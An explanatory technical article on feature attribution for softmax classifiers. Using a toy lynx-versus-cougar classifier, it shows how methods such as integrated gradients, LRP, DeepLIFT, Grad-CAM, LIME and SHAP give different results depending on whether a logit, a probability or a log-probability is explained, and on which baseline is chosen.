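# Feature attribution for multi-class softmax classifiers: what the explanations show and where they mislead

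## Softmax classifiers and what a feature attribution is

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining what a machine-learning model computed for a particular input. The input might be a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, and its features are the pixels, words or measurements that make it up. An attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative number that represents the feature's contribution to the model's output. People often apply these methods to classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several categories, or classes. A classifier with many classes computes many numbers for each input, but an attribution divides up only one of them, so the choice of number matters a great deal.

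### From features to probabilities

A classifier with three or more classes usually works in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, with the symbol z_c for class c. In a linear classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A deep neural network puts many layers of computation before this point, but its last layer still produces one logit per class. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The second step is the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities:

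p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes k makes the results add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Language models use softmax too. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats predicting the next word-piece as classification over a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

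Take a deliberately tiny linear classifier with three classes (lynx, cougar and keyboard) and two features, fur and ear tufts, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its logits are:

z_lynx = 3 · fur + 1 · tufts
z_cougar = 3 · fur − 1 · tufts
z_keyboard = 0

A photograph shows an animal with fur and ear tufts. The classifier's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the classifier predicts lynx. With two on-off features there are only four possible inputs, so a table can list the classifier's output for every one.

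| Fur | Tufts | Logits (lynx, cougar, keyboard) | Probabilities (lynx, cougar, keyboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The third row, ear tufts without fur, is a combination unlikely to appear in a real image, but the formula still returns probabilities for it.

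### Only the gaps between logits count

Divide one class's probability by another's and the shared denominator cancels, which leaves exp(z_a) / exp(z_b). Taking logarithms gives

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b

The lynx logit exceeds the cougar logit by 2, so lynx is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as cougar. Adding 10 to all three logits changes them to 14, 12 and 10, but the probabilities stay the same because the gaps between the logits do. This property is called shift-invariance, and it causes problems for explanations of a single logit.

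A class's probability depends on all the logits, not just its own. With a lynx logit of 4, the lynx probability is 0.867 when the other logits are 2 and 0, but it would fall to about 0.12 if the cougar logit were 6.

The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* course notes point out that a large weight for a class does not guarantee that the feature makes that class more probable, because another class may have a larger weight on the same feature. If the cougar weight on fur were 5 instead of 3, fur would still add 3 to the lynx logit, but for an animal with tufts, adding fur would lower the probability of lynx from 0.665 to about 0.495.

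A binary classifier avoids most of this. It can make do with a single score s and the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which gives the probability p of one class and leaves 1 − p for the other. Here s equals log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the class, and that is where the word "logit" comes from. A softmax over two classes reduces to the same thing, since p_1 = σ(z_1 − z_2). Remove the keyboard from the example and the single score becomes

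s = (3 · fur + tufts) − (3 · fur − tufts) = 2 · tufts

The score in a lynx-or-cougar classifier already compares the two classes, so the fur terms cancel and leave no fur contribution to explain. With three or more classes, the individual scores are still called logits, but a single logit is no longer a log-odds.

Some classifiers with many outputs don't use a softmax. When several labels can be true of one input, as with tags on a photograph, Dive into Deep Learning recommends a separate sigmoid for each label. Three sigmoids turn the scores 4, 2 and 0 into 0.98, 0.88 and 0.5, which add up to well over one. Raising the cougar score lowers the lynx output under a softmax but doesn't change it with separate sigmoids.

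### Dividing up a prediction

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution in a way that covers most of the methods. For a model F with n input features, an input x and a reference input x′, an attribution is a list of n numbers (a_1, …, a_n), where a_i is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. Anyone using this definition has to choose F and x′.

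F has to return a single number, but a classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand, so somebody must first pick one or combine several. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the result the explanation target. Its example is the probability of the model's predicted class. The original input determines that class, which stays the same when features are hidden. If hiding the animal's tufts made "cougar" the top class, the target would still be the probability of lynx.

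Published work has no settled convention on whether to explain a logit or a probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define F, the function to be explained, as having values between 0 and 1, which suits a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the logit of a chosen class. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, allows either in one definition. Implementations can also use a different target from the original method. The original version of Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps over images, used logits, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports implementations that use probabilities.

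Even though we know every weight in this classifier, whether fur or ear tufts mattered more in classifying the photograph as a lynx depends on which number we want to explain. Fur supplied 3 of the 4 points in the lynx logit, and tufts supplied 1. But tufts supplied both points of the lynx logit's lead over cougar, and fur supplied none. For the probability of lynx, the table shows that removing only fur lowers it from 0.867 to 0.665, while removing only tufts lowers it to 0.488, so tufts matter more but fur still matters.

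The same thing happens with real images. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explained an image network's output for the class "passenger car" on a picture containing both a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles counted in favour when they explained the raw score, but the locomotive counted against "passenger car" when they explained the log-odds of that class against all the others together. The locomotive was evidence for the class "locomotive", and under a softmax, raising another class's logit lowers the probability of "passenger car". Samek and colleagues conclude that one must define precisely which quantity to explain, at least where features occur together.

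### What absence means

The other decision is the choice of baseline, x′. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Most models need a value for every feature, so some value has to represent a feature's absence. For image recognition, they regard an all-black picture as the natural choice, and for text they suggest replacing each word's embedding with zeros.

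Sarpong and Commey call a baseline of zeros (a black picture) "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy or the average image. Their objection seems reasonable, since many objects are black. Other baselines in use include the average of the data and samples from the training set.

Changing the baseline can change the attributions even when the model, the input and the target stay the same. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, x_1 · x_2, at an input where both equal 1. Starting from a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, and two standard methods give each feature half of the credit. Starting from (1, 0), the output also rises from 0 to 1, but only the second feature has changed, so it gets all the credit. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

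For the lynx, "no fur, no tufts" is a convenient baseline because all three logits are then 0. The attribution divides among the features the difference between the target's value for the photograph and its value at the baseline. This difference is 4 for the lynx logit, 2 for the lead over cougar, and 0.867 − 0.333, or about 0.53, for the probability. If the baseline is instead a furry animal with no tufts, the difference in the lynx logit is only 1, all of it due to tufts. That would reverse the earlier conclusion about the logit, even though the target is the same. Sarpong and Commey therefore include both the target and the baseline in their checklist of what a study should report.

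### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution in this sense is local, meaning it concerns one input, while a global description concerns the model in general. The two are easy to confuse in a linear classifier because both come from the same weights. The weight of tufts in the lynx logit is 1 for every photograph, but their contribution is that weight times the feature's value, so it is zero for an animal without tufts. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners routinely inspect these products when debugging predictions of linear models.

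Samek and colleagues illustrate local explanation with a network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample, the method attributed the low prediction to little cement and a below-average age, partly offset by a large quantity of blast furnace slag. The explanation could differ for another sample. A global technique might instead search for the input that gives the highest possible score for a class. This can help in checking what the model responds to, but it is little use for understanding a borderline case.

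Samek and colleagues add up local attributions over groups of samples to see how the model treats each group. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods in a common framework, including some that measure how much a model's error over an entire dataset grows when a feature is missing. These methods differ from local attribution in measuring performance, as well as in scope. A feature can matter a great deal to one prediction and hardly at all to average accuracy, for instance because it is rare.

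### Why people want attributions

The most direct use of attributions is debugging. Samek and colleagues trained a network to estimate age group from photographs of people, and the attributions showed that a broad smile counted against the group aged 60 and over. They blamed the uneven mix of ages in the training pictures and added a round of training on a much larger collection of celebrity photographs. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 63.0 per cent and the smile stopped counting against old age, although glasses on older men had apparently become a new cue. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem in which the developer repairs the model and success is measured by how well the repaired model performs on new data. A developer of the lynx classifier would want to know that it cannot tell a lynx from a cougar when the tufts are hidden.

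Scientists want something else, because they use the model to study the world. Samek and colleagues also trained a network to tell male from female speakers. Its attributions picked out the lowest fundamental frequencies of the voice for men and the harmonics just above them for women, which could be checked against earlier research on speech and agreed with it. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, lists the discovery of new knowledge among the purposes of explanation and names false or misleading knowledge as the risk. If a zoologist wants to know whether tufts distinguish lynxes from cougars in nature, a classifier's weights can settle the question only if training happened to get those weights right.

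Auditors and regulators ask about systems already in use, for example whether a protected attribute such as sex significantly affects a model's outputs. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes this continuous checking of deployed systems from laboratory research because the two have different requirements. The European AI Act also requires that deployers of high-risk systems be able to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately" (quoted in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, 2024).

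An attribution helps these people only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, and even a faithful attribution may not be enough. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that methods which explain only the model's function cannot by themselves be used to diagnose faulty data, make scientific discoveries or find out where to intervene. This argument applies most strongly to the zoologist. A developer who wants to know why the classifier returned "lynx" is asking about the function itself, so an explanation of the function is suitable, provided the developer also specifies which of its outputs to explain.

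## How the main methods divide a class score among the inputs

Even with a fixed target and baseline, there are many ways to divide the difference in score among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey sort the methods into four families. The first uses gradients or passes the score backwards through the network, the second adds up gradients along a path, the third alters the input and measures how the output changes, and the fourth uses the Shapley value from game theory. For now, the score F is the lynx logit, 3 · fur + tufts. The photograph has both features, and the baseline has neither.

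### Gradients

The gradient of F consists of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂x_i, each of which gives the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes all of them in one forward and one backward pass, even for an image with many thousands of pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw a "saliency map" of an image for a chosen class. For the lynx logit, the gradient is 3 for fur and 1 for tufts.

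A gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to a feature, regardless of whether the feature is present. Gradient times input, x_i · ∂F/∂x_i, takes presence into account with almost no extra computation. In a linear model it equals the weight times the feature's value, so the attributions for our photograph are again 3 and 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this product implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros.

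Both methods go wrong where the function is flat near the input, a problem called saturation. Sarpong and Commey's example is F(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives the feature 0.034, even though the function has risen by 0.993. Gradients in deep networks can also differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages them over many noisy copies of the input, with one backward pass per copy. This makes the map more stable, but it doesn't fix saturation when the flat region is much wider than the noise.

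### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures the gradient all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, a program takes evenly spaced points on the straight line between the baseline and the input, computes the gradient at each, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. For 1 − exp(−5x), the average slope is 0.993, so the feature is credited with the whole rise. The lynx logit has the same gradient everywhere, so the attributions are again 3 and 1.

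These attributions satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, F changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i as α increases, and adding up that rate along the line gives the total change. If the computed attributions don't add up to F(x) − F(x′), the approximation needs more points.

Completeness holds for any smooth path between the same two points, but the individual shares depend on the path. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) illustrate this with a function of two features that has one small bump. They moved the bump around a circle while explaining the same distant point, and the integrated gradients changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. Their alternative, Reveal-IG, averages the model over broad random variations of the input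 and gradually narrows them to the input. The bump still affected the attributions, but less.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, derive for neural networks, each neuron k splits its share R_k in proportion to what each neuron i supplied to it:

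R_{i←k} = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the output of neuron i and w_ik is the weight on its connection to k. A neuron's share is the sum of what it receives from the neurons above it, and one backward pass is enough to compute all the shares. The lynx logit is 4, of which fur supplied 3 and tufts 1, so fur gets 4 · 3/4 = 3 and tufts get 1.

The denominator can come close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to it. Other variants favour positive contributions. Bach and colleagues require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, but they stress that many ways of dividing the score meet this requirement, and some make no sense. One of their examples splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the cougar logit, 3 − 1 = 2, this gives fur 1.5 and tufts 0.5, even though tufts lowered the score. A result labelled "LRP"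 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the input and a baseline (the "reference") and records how much each neuron's output differs between the two. It then works backwards through the network using "multipliers", which are like derivatives taken over a large step. For a unit that turns a single input x into an output y, the Rescale rule uses Δy/Δx, the total change in y divided by the total change in x. This lets it assign contributions even where the gradient is zero, and the contributions add up to the change in the score. The alternative RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of Δx and averages the effect of each part with and without the other. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass. For the lynx, it gives 3 and 1.

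Guided backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation, except that it discards negative signals at every ReLU, a common network unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. The resulting images tend to look crisp, but they can omit evidence against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a small network in which raising one feature lowers the output, yet that feature always gets an attribution of zero.

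Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops before reaching the pixels. An image network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps A^k, each a coarse grid that records where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a map and averages it over the map's Z cells to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero:

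α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂F/∂A^k_{ij}

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

To give our two-feature classifier such maps, suppose a network detects fur and tufts separately at the head and at the body, averages each map over the two places, and applies the usual weights. The fur map is (1, 1) and the tufts map is (2, 0), so both averages are 1 and the lynx logit is still 4. The gradient in each cell is half the corresponding weight, so α is 1.5 for fur and 0.5 for tufts. The heat map is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 at the head and 1.5 at the body. Grad-CAM has divided the score between the two places and no longer shows fur and tufts separately.

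The two cells add up to 4 only because this network is so simple. In general, Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness, in part because the final ReLU sets negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without it. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its map is coarse (14 × 14 cells in the networks they mention), and software enlarges it to fit the picture.

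### Removing features

Occlusion replaces one feature or patch, runs the model again and records the drop in the score, so it requires no access to the model's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with portions of photographs. Removing fur lowers the lynx logit from 4 to 1 and removing tufts lowers it from 4 to 3, so the attributions are again 3 and 1. The method requires one forward pass for every patch.

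*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes features in random combinations. For an image, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels. It makes many copies of the image with different superpixels greyed out and runs the model on each copy to get a score. Then it fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. For text, LIME removes words instead of superpixels. Every masked copy of our photograph has a logit of exactly 3 · fur + tufts, so the fit recovers coefficients of 3 and 1 however the copies are weighted.

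With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while an image network took about ten minutes. They also note that LIME can't explain well why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no set of present and absent superpixels captures the reason.

### Shapley values

Occlusion removes each feature from the complete input. The Shapley value instead averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could arrive. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players. If v(S) is the score when only the features in set S are present, and n is the number of features, feature i receives

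φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over all sets S that don't contain feature i, and each term is weighted by the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Fur raises the lynx logit by 3 whether it is added first or second, and tufts raise it by 1 either way, so their average contributions are 3 and 1.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^n sets, which is over a million for 20 features and hopeless for pixels. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its popular name, SHAP, along with a cheaper method called Kernel SHAP. They proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no penalty for complexity and gives each combination with s of the n features present the weight

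(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of such combinations. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for combinations of one or three features and 1/8 for pairs. It is infinite for the empty and complete sets, which forces the fit to pass through the baseline and the actual prediction. LIME's weights simply grow as a copy gets closer to the original. In practice Kernel SHAP samples the combinations, so its answers are estimates. For ensembles of decision trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP exploits the branching structure to get exact values quickly.

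### Where the methods part

The methods agree on the lynx because a linear model has one fixed slope per feature and its features never interact. Two small functions are enough to show how the methods differ. The function min(x_1 + x_2, 1) reaches its maximum if either feature is 1, while min(x_1, x_2) needs both features to be 1. Both functions equal 1 at the input in the table, and the baseline for both is (0, 0).

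| Method | Lynx logit (fur, tufts) | min(x_1 + x_2, 1) at (1, 1) | min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Occlusion | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
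| LIME (equal weights) | 3, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the middle column, the gradient is zero because the score stays at 1 when either feature falls slightly. Occlusion also gives each feature zero because the other is enough to keep the score at 1, even though removing both would take it to 0. Integrated gradients gives both features nonzero credit because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path. The Shapley value gives each feature a half because the first feature added gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

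The last column is harder to judge. The smaller feature, x_1, limits the score at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Occlusion gives each feature 1, since removing either one reduces the score to 0, so its attributions add up to 2 for a score of 1. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between their own answer and Shapley's "somewhat subjective", which seems right. (1, 0) suits someone who wants to know what raising a feature slightly would do, while the even split suits someone who wants to know which features were necessary for the score.

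Shrikumar and colleagues found the same difference in a trained network. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserted binding patterns for two proteins, and trained the network to recognise, among other things, when both patterns were present. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave one pattern no positive credit, even when both were present. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

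The methods also often disagree in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### What the axioms settle

Since nobody knows the true attribution for a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have. Besides completeness, they list these:

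- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the scores differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part says that a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
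- **Symmetry:** two interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of them. So does the exact Shapley value with a fixed baseline. The other methods fall short somewhere:

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (first part) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes |
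| Gradient × input | in special cases, such as the lynx logit | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| LRP | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | not in general | depends on the layer |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| LIME | no | not guaranteed | yes |
| Exact Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |

Implementation invariance is the least intuitive of these, and Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with two networks:

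f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

f and g have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the two functions subtract 1 in different places. One table in Sarpong and Commey's survey lists this version of DeepLIFT as implementation invariant, which this example contradicts, while another table lists the property as conditional.

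Both leading methods also come with a proof of uniqueness. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is the only symmetric method that follows a single path. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for completeness, and missingness means that absent features get zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its attribution must not fall. Both theorems can be true even though the methods disagree about min(x_1, x_2), because the theorems apply to different sets of methods. The first covers only single-path methods, while the Shapley value averages over many paths. The second takes v(S) as given, so it does not determine what the score should be when a feature is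 absent.

### What "absent" means

A plain gradient does not compare an input with its absence. Gradient times input compares it with zero, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare it with a baseline the user supplies. The results of occlusion and LIME depend on what replaces the removed parts of the input, such as a grey patch. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequency of each letter at every position as the baseline, or used shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines and averaged the results. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

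SHAP usually replaces missing features with values from a set of background examples. For a linear model with unrelated features, this gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. If the background consists of 100 pictures (50 keyboards, 40 furry animals without tufts, and 10 furry animals with tufts), the average lynx logit is 1.6. Fur is present in half of the pictures and tufts in a tenth, so fur gets 3 · (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and tufts get 1 · (1 − 0.1) = 0.9. These add up to 2.4, the difference between our photograph's logit of 4 and the average. If the background contains only the furry animals, the average logit rises to 3.2, fur gets 0, and tufts get 0.8.

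When features occur together, the scores also depend on which version of the calculation is used. The calculation above is the interventional version, which combines values freely and so scores tufts without fur, an input that never appears in the background. The conditional version uses the average logit among background pictures that share the known features. Every tufted animal in the background has fur, so if tufts come first, they raise the expected logit from 1.6 to 4 and fur adds nothing. If fur comes first, it raises the expected logit from 1.6 to 3.2 and tufts add the remaining 0.8. Averaging the two orders gives 0.8 for fur and 1.6 for tufts, which reverses the interventional ranking even though the model is linear and its weights are visible.

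Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the conditional way but then simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, so the name covers both versions. Researchers disagree about which to prefer. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version relies on the model's response to inputs that never occur. The interventional version has the stronger case for explaining what a classifier computes, since it credits fur and tufts only for their effect on the logit. However, it requires sensible outputs on strange inputs, which a deep network may not produce.

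Some methods average attributions over many baselines. Expected gradients does this for integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP does it for DeepLIFT, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. The attributions then add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the baselines. This avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but the user still has to choose which baselines to include.

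### Methods in use now

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still use them. Murphy and Shrestha describe SHAP and integrated gradients as the two central approaches. *Now you see me!* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) lists Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, a combination of those two, integrated gradients, and gradient times input as the most widely used methods that work across common image networks. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP as exact for tree ensembles and Kernel SHAP as the default when only a model's inputs and outputs are available.

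Researchers have developed new backward rules for transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) show that gradients and a large family of LRP rules are solutions of a single two-player game on the network. On an image transformer, one rule they derived from this game located objects better than earlier transformer-specific backward methods by every measure they used.

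## Explaining a logit, a probability or a log-probability

With the lynx logit as the target, almost every method assigns 3 to fur and 1 to tufts. But the user sees a probability of 0.867, which the softmax computes from the logits. The same methods rank tufts above fur when applied to this probability, because of the derivative of the softmax.

### The derivative of the softmax

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k). When a logit z_i rises slightly, the first term changes only if i is the class c. The second term changes at the rate exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is just p_i. So

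∂ log p_c / ∂z_i = 1[i = c] − p_i

where 1[i = c] equals 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by p_c turns the slope of the log-probability into the slope of the probability:

∂p_c / ∂z_i = p_c · (1[i = c] − p_i)

For our photograph, the lynx probability rises at a rate of 0.115 as the lynx logit rises, and falls at rates of 0.102 and 0.014 as the cougar and keyboard logits rise. The three rates cancel, apart from rounding, because softmax is shift-invariant.

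A feature usually affects several logits at once. Adding up its effects through all of them gives

∂p_c / ∂x_j = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x_j − Σ_r p_r · ∂z_r/∂x_j)

The sum is the feature's average effect on the logits, with each class weighted by its probability. A feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than this average. In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) derive the same condition for a classifier whose class scores are short explicit formulas, from which the slopes can be calculated directly.

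The condition also explains the earlier variant of the classifier, in which the cougar weight on fur was 5. At the photograph, fur raises the lynx logit at a rate of 3, but its probability-weighted average effect across the class logits is 3.96, so the gradient of the lynx probability with respect to fur is about −0.48.

### The lynx example again

In the original classifier, fur has slopes of 3, 3 and 0 on the three logits. Their probability-weighted average is 3 · 0.867 + 3 · 0.117 = 2.952, so fur's slope on the lynx logit exceeds the average by only 0.048. Tufts have slopes of 1, −1 and 0, with a weighted average of 0.750, so their slope on the lynx logit exceeds the average by 0.250. Multiplying these differences by the lynx probability gives gradients of about 0.041 for fur and 0.217 for tufts.

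The ranking reverses because fur supports lynx and cougar equally, and those two classes already share 98 per cent of the probability. Fur can raise the lynx's probability only by reducing the keyboard's, which is 1.6 per cent. Tufts favour the lynx over the cougar, the only other class with a substantial probability.

The Shapley values don't use gradients, but they reverse too. Fur raises the lynx probability by 0.155 if added first (from 0.333 to 0.488) and by 0.202 if added second (from 0.665 to 0.867), which averages to 0.178. Tufts raise it by 0.332 or 0.379, which averages to 0.355. The two values add up to 0.533, the total rise from the baseline.

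| Method | Logit (fur, tufts) | Probability (fur, tufts) | Log-probability (fur, tufts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 1 | 0.041, 0.217 | 0.048, 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 1 | 0.186, 0.347 | 0.358, 0.598 |
| Occlusion | 3, 1 | 0.202, 0.379 | 0.265, 0.575 |
| Shapley value | 3, 1 | 0.178, 0.355 | 0.323, 0.633 |

The methods also give different attributions from each other once the target is a probability or log-probability instead of the logit. This model is linear only up to the logits, and the softmax makes each feature's effect depend on the other feature.

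The gradients in the last two columns differ only by a factor of 0.867, the lynx probability. A heat map usually shows relative values, so a plain gradient map or a Grad-CAM map looks the same for either target. That probably explains why Grad-CAM maps barely differed when Lerma and Lucas compared the two targets on an image network. Their maps from RSI Grad-CAM did differ. This variant collects gradients along a path from a baseline, and the probability changes along the path, so the factor changes too.

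Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, rearranges the same derivative for heat maps. Write E_k for the Grad-CAM map of class k's logit before the final ReLU. The map for the probability of class c is then

p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (E_c − E_k)

so it compares the class with every rival, and likely rivals count most. Cai shows this on a picture of a cat and a boxer dog. When the target was the logit of "tiger cat", Grad-CAM highlighted the boxer as well, but with the probability as the target it did not. The boxer's own map, once subtracted, removes the regions that belong to the dog.

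### Saturation

The drawback of the probability is that it flattens out near 0 and 1. If we multiply every weight in the lynx classifier by five, the photograph's logits become 20, 10 and 0. The prediction is still lynx, and its probability rises to 0.99995. The slope of that probability with respect to the lynx logit is p(1 − p), or about 0.00005, and its gradient falls to 0.00045 for tufts and 0.00000003 for fur.

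The features can be important despite these tiny numbers. Removing the tufts would cut the lynx probability from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the gradient does not reflect this because the probability is almost flat near the photograph. Rescaling the map would make it visible but would still leave tufts outweighing fur by about 15,000 to 1. The logit's gradients are 15 and 5, in the same proportion as before.

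Real networks can produce probabilities much closer to 1 than this. In one of Cai's examples, an image network gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when the target was the logit but failed to when the target was the probability.

Path methods avoid most of the problem because they start at a baseline where the probability is still well below 1. In the enlarged classifier, the lynx probability rises from 0.333 at the empty baseline to 0.99995 at the photograph. Integrated gradients assigns 0.198 of this rise to fur and 0.469 to tufts, while Shapley values assign 0.087 to fur and 0.580 to tufts.

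Four-fifths of the rise happens in the first fifth of the path, so integrated gradients needs enough points to measure it accurately. With 20 evenly spaced points, the attributions add up to 0.581 instead of 0.667, an error of about 13 per cent.

In deep networks, the flat part of the path can distort the attribution even with many points. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that gradients from stretches where the output hardly changes contribute disproportionately to the final attribution. Completeness does not rule this out, because the contributions of individual pixels can be large and still nearly cancel in total. Their variant of the method relies mainly on the stretches where the output changes, and on ImageNet classifiers it was more faithful and less sensitive to noise than the standard version.

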